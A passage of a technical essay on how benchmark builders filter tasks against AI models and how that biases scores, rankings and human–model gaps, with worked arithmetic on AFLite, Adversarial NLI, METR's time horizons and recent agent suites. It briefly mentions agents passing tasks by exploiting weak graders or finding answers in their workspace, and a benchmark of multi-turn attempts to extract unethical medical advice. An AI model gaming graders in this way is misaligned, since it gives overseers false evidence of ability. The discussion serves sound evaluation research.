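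AFLite deletes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. The researchers first trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those questions. They used the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. In each round, they trained 64 simple linear classifiers on random sets of 10,000 embeddings and had each classifier predict the answers to the questions it had not seen. A question's predictability score is the share of those predictions that are right. The researchers then deleted the questions with the highest scores, up to 500 per round, as long as they scored at least 0.75. They stopped when fewer than 500 questions met that threshold.

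Filtering left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the original set. Humans scored 94.0% on the test set and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. When RoBERTa was given only the words near the blank, it scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% by January 2022, within three points of humans, so the gap that the filter had opened lasted at most two and a half years. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples.

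AFLite also weakened the safeguard of pairing each question with a twin, because it often deleted only one of the two. A model that simply associates trophies with being large gets one twin right and the other wrong, so it gains nothing when both are present. About a third of the surviving questions had no twin according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half.

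### The same questions before and after filtering

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to existing datasets, so scores can be compared before and after filtering. Their main example is SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. They filtered SNLI three times, with embeddings from increasingly strong models. The scores below are percentages, and guessing gives about 33%. The "hypothesis only" column shows RoBERTa's score without the premise.

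| Source of embeddings | Humans | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.1 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 72.0 |
| ESIM (weakest) | 82.3 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 53.6 |
| BERT | 80.3 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa (strongest) | 77.8 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 48.5 |

On the full dataset, RoBERTa scores 4.5 points above humans. This is possible because the official label is the one that most annotators chose, and a model can learn to predict the majority's choice better than one person does. Filtering reverses the ranking, with humans leading by 3, 9 or 15 points, depending on which model supplied the embeddings.

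The apparent improvement from BERT to its successor RoBERTa also depends on the filter model. RoBERTa scores 1.3 points higher on the full dataset, 4.2 higher after filtering with ESIM, 9.6 higher after filtering with BERT and 5.6 higher after filtering with RoBERTa itself. The gap is largest when BERT, the earlier model, did the filtering, as in the 100-task example above.

The researchers retrained the models on filtered data before testing them, so part of the drop in scores comes from the smaller training set. That part is small, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random subset the same size as the most heavily filtered one. Filtering in repeated rounds also contributed to the drop. RoBERTa scored 62.6% with repeated rounds, but 72.1% when the researchers used a single model to remove the most predictable questions in one pass, keeping the same number of questions.

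### People writing questions against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) replaced the algorithm with human writers. A paid writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label. The filter model immediately predicted the label. If the prediction was correct, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the hypothesis, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and that passed this check.

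The first round used BERT as the filter model. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models, each group trained on the questions from previous rounds. The later models were harder to fool. Writers produced a confirmed model error in 18% of attempts in the first round, but in only 8% to 9% in the other two.

BERT scored 91.3% on SNLI but, by construction, 0% on the first test set. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 92.6% on SNLI and 47.6% on that test set. Its lead over BERT was therefore 1.3 points on ordinary questions and nearly 48 points on questions selected against BERT. In the later rounds, writers worked against a randomly chosen member of a group of RoBERTa models each time, so regression to the mean lifted the groups' scores above zero, to 19.3% and 20.4%. Both scores are well below guessing, which suggests that the models in a group shared most of their weaknesses.

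The clearest evidence of a filter-model penalty comes from the scores after every model had trained on all three rounds.

| Model | Round 1 (BERT as filter) | Round 2 (RoBERTa as filter) | Round 3 (RoBERTa as filter) | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on questions chosen because BERT got them wrong, but by less than one point on questions chosen because RoBERTa itself got them wrong. XLNet, which was never used as a filter model, trails RoBERTa on SNLI and in the first round but leads in the second and third. The test sets have only 1,000 to 1,200 questions, so XLNet's 1.8-point lead in the second round could be chance, and its lead in the third could reflect the wider range of texts used in that round. Still, the reversal coincides with the switch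 from BERT to RoBERTa as the filter model.

### How filtering changes the ranking of models

Jason Phang and colleagues tested this penalty systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used two datasets on inference between sentences (SNLI and MNLI) and two multiple-choice tests of common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA). They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation questions, not the training data. They used each of 18 pretrained models as the filter model in turn, from a small one trained on a million words to one with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested all 18 on every resulting set. They averaged their results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

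Filtering made the questions harder for nearly every model, and stronger filter models made them harder still. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. Filtering lowered scores less on the common-sense datasets, where most models stayed far above chance. A few of the weakest models did slightly better with stronger filter models, perhaps because a strong filter model also removes some questions that contradict the simple rules weak models rely on.

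The ranking of the models depended on which model was used to filter the questions. On the two common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but on SNLI and MNLI, filtering with strong models scrambled the ranking. Some of this reordering is probably noise. If 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, neighbours in the ranking are about 0.6 points apart on average, while chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 points on a set of 1,000 questions.

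On a set filtered by their own pretrained base, nearly all models fell several places in the ranking and none rose. Noise cannot explain this, because it would have moved mid-ranked models up about as often as down. The tested model and the filter model were separate copies of the same base, each trained on the task independently, so the weaknesses they shared must have come largely from pretraining.

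Filtering also favoured questions on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each evaluation question in SNLI and MNLI. Their labels matched the official answer 88% of the time on the full sets, but only about 73% of the time on the questions that remained after filtering with the strongest model. Among the questions that AFLite removed in its first round, the figure was about 90%. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the contested questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) illustrates what an ambiguous question might look like by asking whether eating a burrito implies eating a sandwich. Most American speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes. Having many contested questions in a benchmark lowers the human baseline along with the model scores, which fits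 the ten-point fall in human accuracy that Le Bras and colleagues found on SNLI.

Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in Adversarial NLI and in a reading test built the same way. They advise researchers to test many models on a filtered set and never to judge its difficulty by the filter model's score. They suggest that using several filter models at once might spread the penalty among them but would still favour contested questions, because filtering with each model they tried did so.

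### Lost skills or lost shortcuts

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering on more basic grounds. A test of reading should cover every skill that reading requires, including those that current models have mastered. A filter removes the questions that the filter model answers correctly, so the test no longer covers the skills that model has mastered. A new model can then reach the top of the leaderboard either by making fewer errors than the filter model or just by making different ones, like the rival company's model in the 100-task example. Developers could exploit this by pretraining on text that the filter model never saw.

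Another invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Half the questions in a pool test grammar and half test arithmetic. The filter model solves 95% of the grammar questions and 40% of the arithmetic ones, while a rival solves 60% of both, so the filter model leads by 67.5% to 60% on the full pool. Removing the questions that the filter model solves in one run leaves a set that is 92% arithmetic. The rival still scores 60% on this set, but the filter model scores only 44% in a fresh run. A developer who made a model much worse at grammar to improve its arithmetic would appear to have made progress on the filtered set.

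Defenders of filtering reply that much of what it removes never measured a skill. Le Bras and colleagues point out that models could classify 72% of SNLI pairs without reading the premise, so the models could not have been reasoning about how the two sentences relate. Bowman and Dahl accept that filtering can remove such questions. There is also evidence that models trained on the remaining questions generalize better. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on filtered SNLI and on a random subset of the same size, then tested both versions on sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer. On one type of pair, the version trained on filtered data scored 94.1% and the other scored 56.6%. On questions that need knowledge of the world, however, the version trained on the random subset did better, scoring 56.4% against 53.9%.

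These results concern training data, and a good training set isn't necessarily a fair test. The central disagreement is whether a model solves a question by a shortcut if a simple classifier can predict the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues give the example of a question that asks what "them" refers to when a monkey plays with some balls and ignores some blocks because it finds "them" exciting. AFLite removed this question because a positive word goes with the thing the monkey likes, but a person might well reason in the same way.

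The SNLI table roughly separates the two effects. Filtering with ESIM, the weakest model, accounts for 78% of the total fall in the hypothesis-only score but less than half of the fall in RoBERTa's full score. Moving from ESIM to RoBERTa as the filter model lowered the hypothesis-only score by 5 more points, the full score by another 16, and human accuracy by 4.5. The weakest filter had therefore already removed most of the measurable shortcuts. The stronger filters may have removed shortcuts that the hypothesis-only test can't detect, but they probably also removed many questions that RoBERTa could answer without shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete questions that are just easy.

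Bowman and Dahl would rather keep the easy questions and make the test larger, with more careful labels, but this would be expensive. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even with optimistic assumptions about how fast annotators work.

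### Training on the test task

A later model can also score higher on a benchmark because its developers trained it for that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leaking the test questions into the training data. A developer might add many multiple-choice questions from other sources to a model's pretraining text, which breaks no rule.

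The researchers compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both tests after the researchers gave every model the same extra training, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. When only older models were compared, those given similar training beat copies without it by about as much as the newer models had led. Giving every model the same extra training also moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model by 21.

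HellaSwag provides the clearest way to distinguish this effect from that of a filter. In its usual format, a model's answer is the ending to which it assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models did much better than older ones. The filtered questions were the same in both formats, so the filter can't explain the difference. Extra training on multiple-choice questions removed the newer models' lead.

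Both effects can occur together, as Adversarial NLI shows. When Nie and colleagues added the second round's training questions, RoBERTa's score on that round rose from 19.3% to 44.3%, while its score on SNLI rose by only 0.1 points. BERT, which was not the filter model in that round, gained 12.6 points from the same addition. Training on these questions probably explains a similar amount of RoBERTa's 25-point gain. Much of the rest may come from RoBERTa's artificially low starting score as the filter model, although a stronger model may also learn more from the same examples.

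### What carries over to research tasks

The finding most likely to apply to research tasks is that a filter penalises models related to the filter model. The penalty came from shared pretraining, and successive agents from one company often have much in common too. The bias towards contested questions should also apply, because a research task with an ambiguous goal or a faulty grader resembles a sentence pair with a disputed label. The ambiguous submissions to Terminal-Bench 3 had pass rates as low as those of hard tasks.

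AFLite trained each classifier on 10,000 questions, but FrontierCS 2 has only 48 tasks, too few to learn which features make a task predictable. Builders of a benchmark this small have to run an agent on each task instead and see whether it fails. They also can't detect the distortions that Phang and colleagues measured, because with one run per task and a pass rate near 50%, chance moves a score on 48 tasks by about 7 points, enough to hide a fall of several places in a ranking.

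The larger tests that Bowman and Dahl recommend are also impractical. Half a million labelled questions would cost $1 million, which would pay for only about 110 expert runs at the $9,123 average that Jaffe and Sherburn report. Giving every agent the same practice would be just as difficult, because it would require many research tasks outside the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable, but add that this matters less if developers lack it too.

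Filtering distorts results less in one respect when scores are continuous. BERT had to score zero on the first round of Adversarial NLI because every answer was either right or wrong. If the cut-off is 1.0, an agent that reaches 0.95 of a published method's result has failed and the task stays in the suite, but the recorded score still shows that the agent came close. The choice of cut-off then matters as much as the choice of filter model. A cut-off of 0.9 would remove that task, and the agent's average on the remaining tasks would fall.

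Research tasks have no generated wrong answers, so the flaw that let BERT solve SWAG can't recur in the same form. But Bowman and Dahl's objection is more serious for research tasks because they have no answer options to replace. When SWAG's builders replaced a wrong ending that was too easy to spot, they kept the rest of the question. Builders of a research suite who drop a task because an agent solved it also lose its test of a skill, such as finding a bug in a training script. In a suite of 48 tasks, that may have been the only task that tested the skill.

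Agents can still take shortcuts, for example by exploiting a weak grader or finding the answer in their workspace. Sakaguchi and colleagues had to infer from embeddings which of 47,000 questions were open to a shortcut. A research suite has few enough tasks that its builders can read the transcript of each successful run, as the reviewers of HealthAgentBench did, and repair the tasks that an agent solved by a trick while keeping those it solved by good research.

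## How recent agent benchmarks screen tasks against models

In 2026, the strictest builders of agent benchmarks wrote every task to trip up agents, while the least strict dropped only the groups of tasks that every agent solved. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AARRI-Bench, the only suite in the table below that tests AI research. The other four, including APEX-Accounting and HealthAgentBench, are useful because their builders documented how they screened tasks. The table runs roughly from the strongest screen to the weakest, and a dash marks an unknown.

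| Suite | Filter models | Rule | Candidates | Kept | Are the filter models ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARRI-Bench | None named | Write tasks that are easy for people and likely to trip agents | – | 82 | – |
| FrontierScience | OpenAI's internal models | Discard or rewrite some questions that a model answers correctly | – | Over 700 | Not by name |
| APEX-Accounting | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Keep the 10 simulated workplaces with the lowest scores | 599 | 160 | Two of three |
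| AGORA | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Drop tasks that all three solve | At least 464 | 362 | All three |
| HealthAgentBench | The evaluated agents | Drop categories in which every agent passes every task | – | 75 | All |

### Selecting while writing the tasks

For AARRI-Bench, researchers ranging from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students wrote tasks about the differences between agents and people. In the first of three rounds, they drew on difficulties they had met when using agents for research. The organisers then gave each writer feedback and a direction for further tasks, and finally changed or removed overlapping tasks. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which every result ends in the same digit. Only Claude Opus 4.7, running in the Claude Code software, detected this. In another, a supervisor tells the agent to change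 an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 because the hypothesis predicts it.

The best of 16 combinations of model and agent software completed 56 of the 82 tasks (68.3%), with one attempt at each. The runner-up completed 53, a difference that chance could easily produce. Wang and colleagues report no human scores alongside these results, so their description of the tasks as "straightforward for human researchers" rests on their own judgement.

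This design selects tasks for their large AI–human gap, which makes the covariance between a task's gap and its survival positive. The selection therefore can't shrink the overall gap. A filter based only on model failures can shrink it if experts struggle even more than models on the surviving tasks.

In the 100-task example, suppose the builders keep a task only if an expert solves it and the current model fails it, with one attempt each. About 29 tasks remain, and the recorded gap between expert and model on them is 100 points. In fresh attempts, the experts score 68% and the model 37%, a gap of 31 points, compared with 23 on the full pool.

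AARRI-Bench's published agent scores come from runs made after the tasks were written, so they don't include the recorded zero. The risk of bias is in the assumed human score. A reader who assumes that people would score 100% gets a gap of 32 points between people and the best agent, but if people scored 80%, the gap would be 12 points. Estimating the size of the bias would require human attempts and a set of research tasks that weren't chosen for the gap between people and agents.

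METR applies a milder form of selection at the same stage by making tasks that models may manage in one to two years. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's note gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months for this horizon, so tasks aimed one to two years ahead would be about 3 to 16 times as long as those current models can handle. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months before the note, and at that faster pace models would reach such tasks in 6 to 14 months.

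Adding longer tasks doesn't by itself distort the horizon, because METR fits a curve of success against task length and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%. The horizon shifts if developers favour tasks that are harder for models than others of the same length. If the chosen tasks were as hard for models as typical tasks twice as long, every model's measured horizon would halve. The doubling time would stay the same as long as every model's horizon shrank by the same factor. According to the note, this trend is more important than any particular model's horizon.

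The shift may not be equal, since developers know the weaknesses of the models they are using at the time. In the other direction, the note points out that tasks a program can grade tend to overestimate how well models do real work, because developers can train models on any such task. There are no rejected tasks with which to measure either effect.

A suite's tasks can seem chosen to match the abilities of current agents even if its builders never formally screened them against models. For example, the builders of FrontierCS 2 estimate that its median task is about as hard as the strongest agent can handle.

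### Keeping the tasks that models fail

OpenAI screened FrontierScience, its set of questions in physics, chemistry and biology, against its own unreleased models. According to *FrontierScience* (2026), if an internal model answered a preliminary question correctly, the question counted as invalid and its writer had to update it. This is similar to letting authors resubmit a task until the model fails. In the 100-task example, allowing five equally hard versions raised the filter model's fresh score from 30% to 43%, because many of the final versions had passed the filter by luck. If each update makes a question harder, a larger share of the final questions pass because they are hard rather than by luck.

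OpenAI says the full set has over 700 questions, 160 of which are in the released "gold" set. The gold set includes 60 research problems written by scientists who have doctorates or are working towards them, and GPT-5.2 scored 25% on these. Measuring the bias against the internal models would require running both internal and outside models on the rejected and final versions.

*APEX-Accounting* kept only the ten hardest workplaces because strong models scored consistently high on the full set of candidates, which made the models hard to tell apart. It chose the ten from workplaces with at least 16 approved tasks and released the eleventh-hardest as a public practice set.

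Human performance on the surviving tasks is unusually well documented. After the filtering, accountants who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers matched the reference on 273 of 276 grading criteria, which implies that few of the surviving tasks can be faulty. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on the full benchmark, more than 40 percentage points below the accountants' score on their 20 tasks.

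The filter's contribution to that gap depends on the correlation between a task's gap and whether the task was kept. It equals that correlation times the standard deviation of the gap across the full pool, times √((1 − P(kept))/P(kept)). The builders kept 27% of the candidates, so the last factor is about 1.66. The confidence interval around Claude Fable 5's score implies that its results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the spread was similar in the full pool, each 0.1 of correlation added about 4 points to the gap, and a correlation of 0.5 would account for about 20 points, or nearly half of the gap. Calculating the actual correlation would require the scores on the dropped tasks.

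Two of the three filter models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also on the leaderboard, in fourth and eighth place out of nine. The builders accept that the filter may have lowered the scores of these models and their relatives. They doubt that it determined the ranking, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successors of two filter models, came first and third. Any penalty was therefore too small to keep those two models out of the top three, but they might have led by more without the filter.

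The public practice set offers a rough check on whether the filter models share strengths with other models from the same companies. It comes from the workplace where the filter models did best among the eleven, so if the strengths are shared, the other models should also do unusually well there. On average, the four models from the filter models' companies scored 10.2 points higher on the practice set than on the leaderboard, and the other five scored 3.1 points higher. Claude Opus 4.8 was 5 points behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on the leaderboard and 9 points ahead on the practice set.

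The 7-point difference between the two groups is consistent with a filter penalty, but the evidence is weak. The practice set has only ten tasks, all set in one law firm, and each model's score on it is uncertain by about 8 points. Grok 4.5 gained 10.3 points even though it is unrelated to any filter model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a filter model, gained only 4.6.

### Dropping only what every model solves

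AGORA provides better data because Guo and colleagues tested more models on some of the tasks they had dropped. They took 102 questions about workplace documents that all three filter models had solved and gave them to the two strongest models not used in the filter. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 92.2% and GLM-5.1 solved 95.1%, compared with 59.4% and 50.0% on the published questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the dropped questions were easy for strong models in general and that the filter doesn't appear to favour particular models.

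The same data show roughly how much the filter contributed to Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5, which was one of the models used to filter the questions. On the 362 published questions, Gemini answered 215 correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 198. Gemini solved 94 of the 102 dropped questions, while GPT-5.5 had solved all of them during filtering. With the dropped questions included, Gemini scores 309 out of 464 and GPT-5.5 scores 300, so the lead shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to 1.9.

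The true effect could be smaller or larger. GPT-5.5's perfect record on the dropped questions includes some luck, since only solved questions were dropped, and a fresh run would probably put Gemini further ahead. But the filter may have removed more questions than the 102 in the sample. If GPT-5.5 solved every dropped question and Gemini solved 92% of them, the two models would tie at about 217 dropped questions.

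The filter removed questions from only five of AGORA's eight archives. In those five, Gemini leads 62% to 52%. In the other three (healthcare, law and technology), GPT-5.5 leads 60% to 54%. The filter may explain part of this reversal, but not all of it. Restoring the 102 removed questions still leaves Gemini almost 5 points ahead in the five filtered archives, so the models probably have different strengths.

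Dropping questions also changes the gap between people and models. On a sample of 40 published questions, graduate researchers scored 82.5% and the best model 60.0%, a gap of 22.5 points. Nobody tested people on the 102 dropped questions. If people did at least as well on those as on the published ones, restoring the dropped questions would reduce the gap to between 15 and 19 points. However, with only 40 questions, sampling error alone could move the gap by 10 points.

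A lenient screen can still leave many tasks that no model solves, such as the 27 in *Claw-Eval-Live*. The tasks that best separate the models in that suite require exact figures from several sources. One example is a monthly reconciliation for an online shop, where an agent that makes only partial use of its tools loses many points.

*HealthAgentBench* has the weakest of the five screens because it removes only whole categories. A task that every agent passes can stay if any agent fails another task in the same category. A category is unlikely to be removed by luck, since every agent must pass every task in it. With six agents and eight tasks, that takes 48 passes out of 48. If each attempt had a 95% chance of passing, this would happen 9% of the time.

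This rule can't change the ranking of the agents in the recorded results, because each agent passed every dropped task and restoring those tasks would add the same number of passes to every total. It does widen the gaps between their percentage scores. Claude Opus 5 passed 24 of the 75 remaining tasks and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 43, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the dropped categories contained 25 tasks, the totals would be 49 and 68 out of 100, a difference of 19 points. A reader who knew the number of dropped tasks could correct every score by adding that number to both the passes and the total number of tasks.

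Builders can also make a suite harder without dropping any tasks. HealthAgentBench combines several questions into one task and counts the task as passed only if every answer is right, so that guessing is unlikely to succeed. If each task contains ten independent questions, an agent that answers 90% of questions correctly passes about 35% of tasks, while an expert who answers 95% correctly passes about 60%. The gap between them grows from 5 percentage points per question to 25 per task.

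AARRI-Bench's results show that all-or-nothing scoring can make the improvement from one model to the next look larger. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B and the newer Qwen-3.6-Plus on the same tasks in the same agent software. The share of tasks completed rose from 40.2% to 59.8%, or about 20 points, while the share of individual checks passed rose from 72.9% to 84.8%, or about 12 points.

### Retiring whole benchmarks

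Laboratories sometimes drop a whole benchmark once their models approach its ceiling, much as HealthAgentBench's builders drop a category. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and plans to stop reporting it.

Retiring a benchmark, like removing solved tasks, can widen the average gap between people and models. OpenAI gives an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA and a score of 92% for GPT-5.2, so experts trail the model by 22 points. If a laboratory reports GPQA and three other benchmarks on which experts lead by 20 points each, the experts' average lead is 9.5 points. Retiring GPQA raises that average to 20 points, although no model has become worse. In this case the retired scores remain public, so anyone can put them back into the average.

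Benchmarks can be retired because of contamination as well as saturation. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cites growing contamination, meaning that test material has leaked into the data models learn from. The company recommended another set of software tasks, SWE-bench Pro, but it also estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Some have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which raises scores, while others have misleading instructions that contradict the tests, which lowers scores. If all the broken tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score about 70%, and comparing it with a human reference score of 100% would show a 30-point gap unrelated to ability.

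A laboratory can also keep a saturated evaluation and warn readers about it. Anthropic says in its report on Mythos 5.1 that its test of automated influence campaigns appears saturated, but it still gives the result for a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards. A score near the ceiling can show that a model has reached a level of concern, but not how far the model exceeds that level.

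These examples concern science questions, software tasks and influence campaigns rather than AI research, but the same arithmetic would apply to a laboratory that retired its AI research tasks as its models learned to solve them. If each new suite starts with low scores, a reader who looks only at the latest will see a persistent gap, even if models have solved every task in the earlier ones.

### Testing for an effect on the filter models

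Benchmark builders who filter tasks with some of the same models they rank can test whether this affected the results. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from another field. It measures whether models resist attempts to obtain unethical medical advice over several turns of a Japanese conversation. Liu, Li and colleagues started with 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five filter models refused to answer. The five came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

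This filter is expected to bias scores in the opposite direction from a filter that keeps tasks models fail. A refusal counts as good behaviour, so the filter kept questions that some of the screening models handled well. Models related to the screening models might therefore get higher safety scores than they would on the unfiltered questions.

Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from these five families with three general-purpose models from outside them. The 15 models averaged about 7.3 on a ten-point safety scale, and the other three averaged 6.2. A rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means (0.03 to 2.11) narrowly excluded zero. With only three outside models, the comparison could easily miss a real bias of a point or more.

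The comparison also can't separate bias from ability. The Claude and GPT models averaged 8.8, while the Gemini and DeepSeek models averaged 5.7 and 5.6, below the outside models. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to better safety training, and note that the other filter families averaged 5.96, slightly below the outside models. But removing the two highest-scoring families from one group after seeing the results would lower that group's average whether or not the filter was biased.

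The study also checked Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both the filter and the ranking. It scored 9.06, lower than Claude Opus 4.1, which was not a filter model and scored 9.36. This is only weak evidence against a bias, because Opus is the larger model and larger models in the study generally had higher safety scores.

Their most informative test addressed the related question of whether models did better on conversations written by their own family. For each of three families, they sampled 300 such conversations and 300 written by other families. They subtracted the model's average and the question's average from each score to remove differences in overall ability and difficulty. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. Raw family averages would have hidden the Claude result because Claude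 models score so highly overall.

Builders of agent benchmarks could test for a filter penalty in the same way by screening half of their candidate tasks with one model and half with another. In the earlier example, two models both score 54% on the full pool. In fresh runs, each would score 30% on the tasks it had screened and 44% on the tasks the other had screened. The 14-point gap would reveal the penalty, even though the two models' average scores across both halves would be equal.

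## What happens when tasks that human experts fail are removed

Suppose experts solve 60 of the 100 tasks in a candidate pool, and an AI agent solves 30 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40. The experts score 60% on the pool and the agent scores 46%, a gap of 14 points. The builders then apply an expert-success filter, which drops the 40 tasks the experts failed. On the remaining 60 tasks, the experts score 100% and the agent scores 50%, a gap of 50 points.

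| | Agent solved | Agent failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts solved | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Experts failed | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The experts' lead on the full pool is the 30 tasks that only they solved minus the 16 that only the agent solved. The filter keeps all 30 and removes all 16, so the filtered gap is 50 points no matter how the agent did on the removed tasks. If the agent had solved 30 of the 40 removed tasks instead of 16, it would have tied with the experts at 60% on the pool. If it had solved all 40, it would have led by 10 points. The filtered suite would still show the experts 50 points ahead in both cases. An agent can at best tie on such a suite, because it includes only tasks the experts solved, which fixes their recorded score at 100%.

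The filter works as intended if the 40 tasks are broken, for example because the grader rejects every answer. Nobody can solve them, so the agent scores 30% on the full pool and the experts score 60%. This 30-point gap is too small because the broken tasks count as failures for both. On the 60 sound tasks, the agent scores 50% and the experts score 100%, so filtering gives the correct gap of 50 points.

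The agent's results help tell these cases apart. A task that the agent solved honestly can't be impossible, so the experts really did fail the 16 tasks that only the agent solved. The 24 tasks that nobody solved may be broken or just very hard. Dropping only those 24 would raise the gap from 14 points to 18 but could not change which side is ahead. Someone still has to read the agent's transcripts, because a faulty grader can reject good work and accept a trick.

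### Luck in the experts' results

Whether an expert solves a task also depends partly on chance. Suppose that the builders in the earlier example with easy, middle and hard tasks give each task to one expert and keep the tasks that the expert solves. About 77 of the 100 remain. The recorded human score is 100%, but new experts would score only 82% on the same tasks. Regression to the mean therefore lowers the human score on retesting, whereas it raises the model's score when the builders keep only tasks that the model failed.

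The current model scores 62% on the 77 tasks. It trails the recorded human score by 38 points and new experts by 20, compared with 23 on the pool. The true gap shrinks slightly because experts fail hard tasks most often, and in this example their lead over the model is largest on those tasks. The later model's lead over the current one falls only from 14 points to 13.

A more lenient rule keeps a task if any of three experts solves it. This leaves the suite nearly intact, with about 96 tasks, and the gap measured with new experts is 22 points, close to the pool's. But builders would wrongly report a gap of 44 points if they recorded a human score of 100% because at least one expert had solved each task.

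METR used a lenient rule of this kind to check that its tasks were possible. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that people completed every task at least once, though many of these attempts came from METR's own staff and don't count towards the human baseline. METR was stricter with its shortest tasks, which take a few seconds each. Three or four employees tried each one, and METR dropped 5 of 71 because more than one person failed. Removing 7% of a pool can't distort an average much. By the formula in the opening section, a correlation of 0.1 between a task's gap and whether it was kept would move the mean gap by only 0.03 standard deviations.

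### METR's time-horizon method

When METR measures an agent's time horizon, it uses human attempts to set the length of each task, not to compare success rates. The original study used 170 tasks. HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, supplied 97 of them, and 7 were eight-hour machine learning problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 were single steps, such as choosing which file to open. One HCAST task, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, took people 56 minutes.

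Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is again the logistic function and t is the length of the task in human time. The fit chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

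For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. This filters attempts, rather than tasks, by expert success. It discards between 38% and 49% of the human attempts at the longer tasks, depending on which of two totals in the study one uses.

For RE-Bench tasks, METR instead gave people a fixed eight hours, rated every task as eight hours long, and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

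### Why METR leaves out failed attempts

METR excluded failed human attempts partly because estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would have required many more attempts at each task. It also wanted to exclude failures that have no counterpart in a model. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR's bonuses for successful attempts made this worse, because a struggling contractor could earn more by guessing quickly or by quitting and moving on to a better-suited task.

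Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to run out of time or give up. The effect is largest on long tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and modelled the variation as lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural log units. The table applies that spread to four invented tasks. It assumes that everyone would eventually finish but has to stop after eight hours, roughly the limit for METR's contractors.

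| Typical time to finish | People who finish within 8 hours | Recorded length, successes only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
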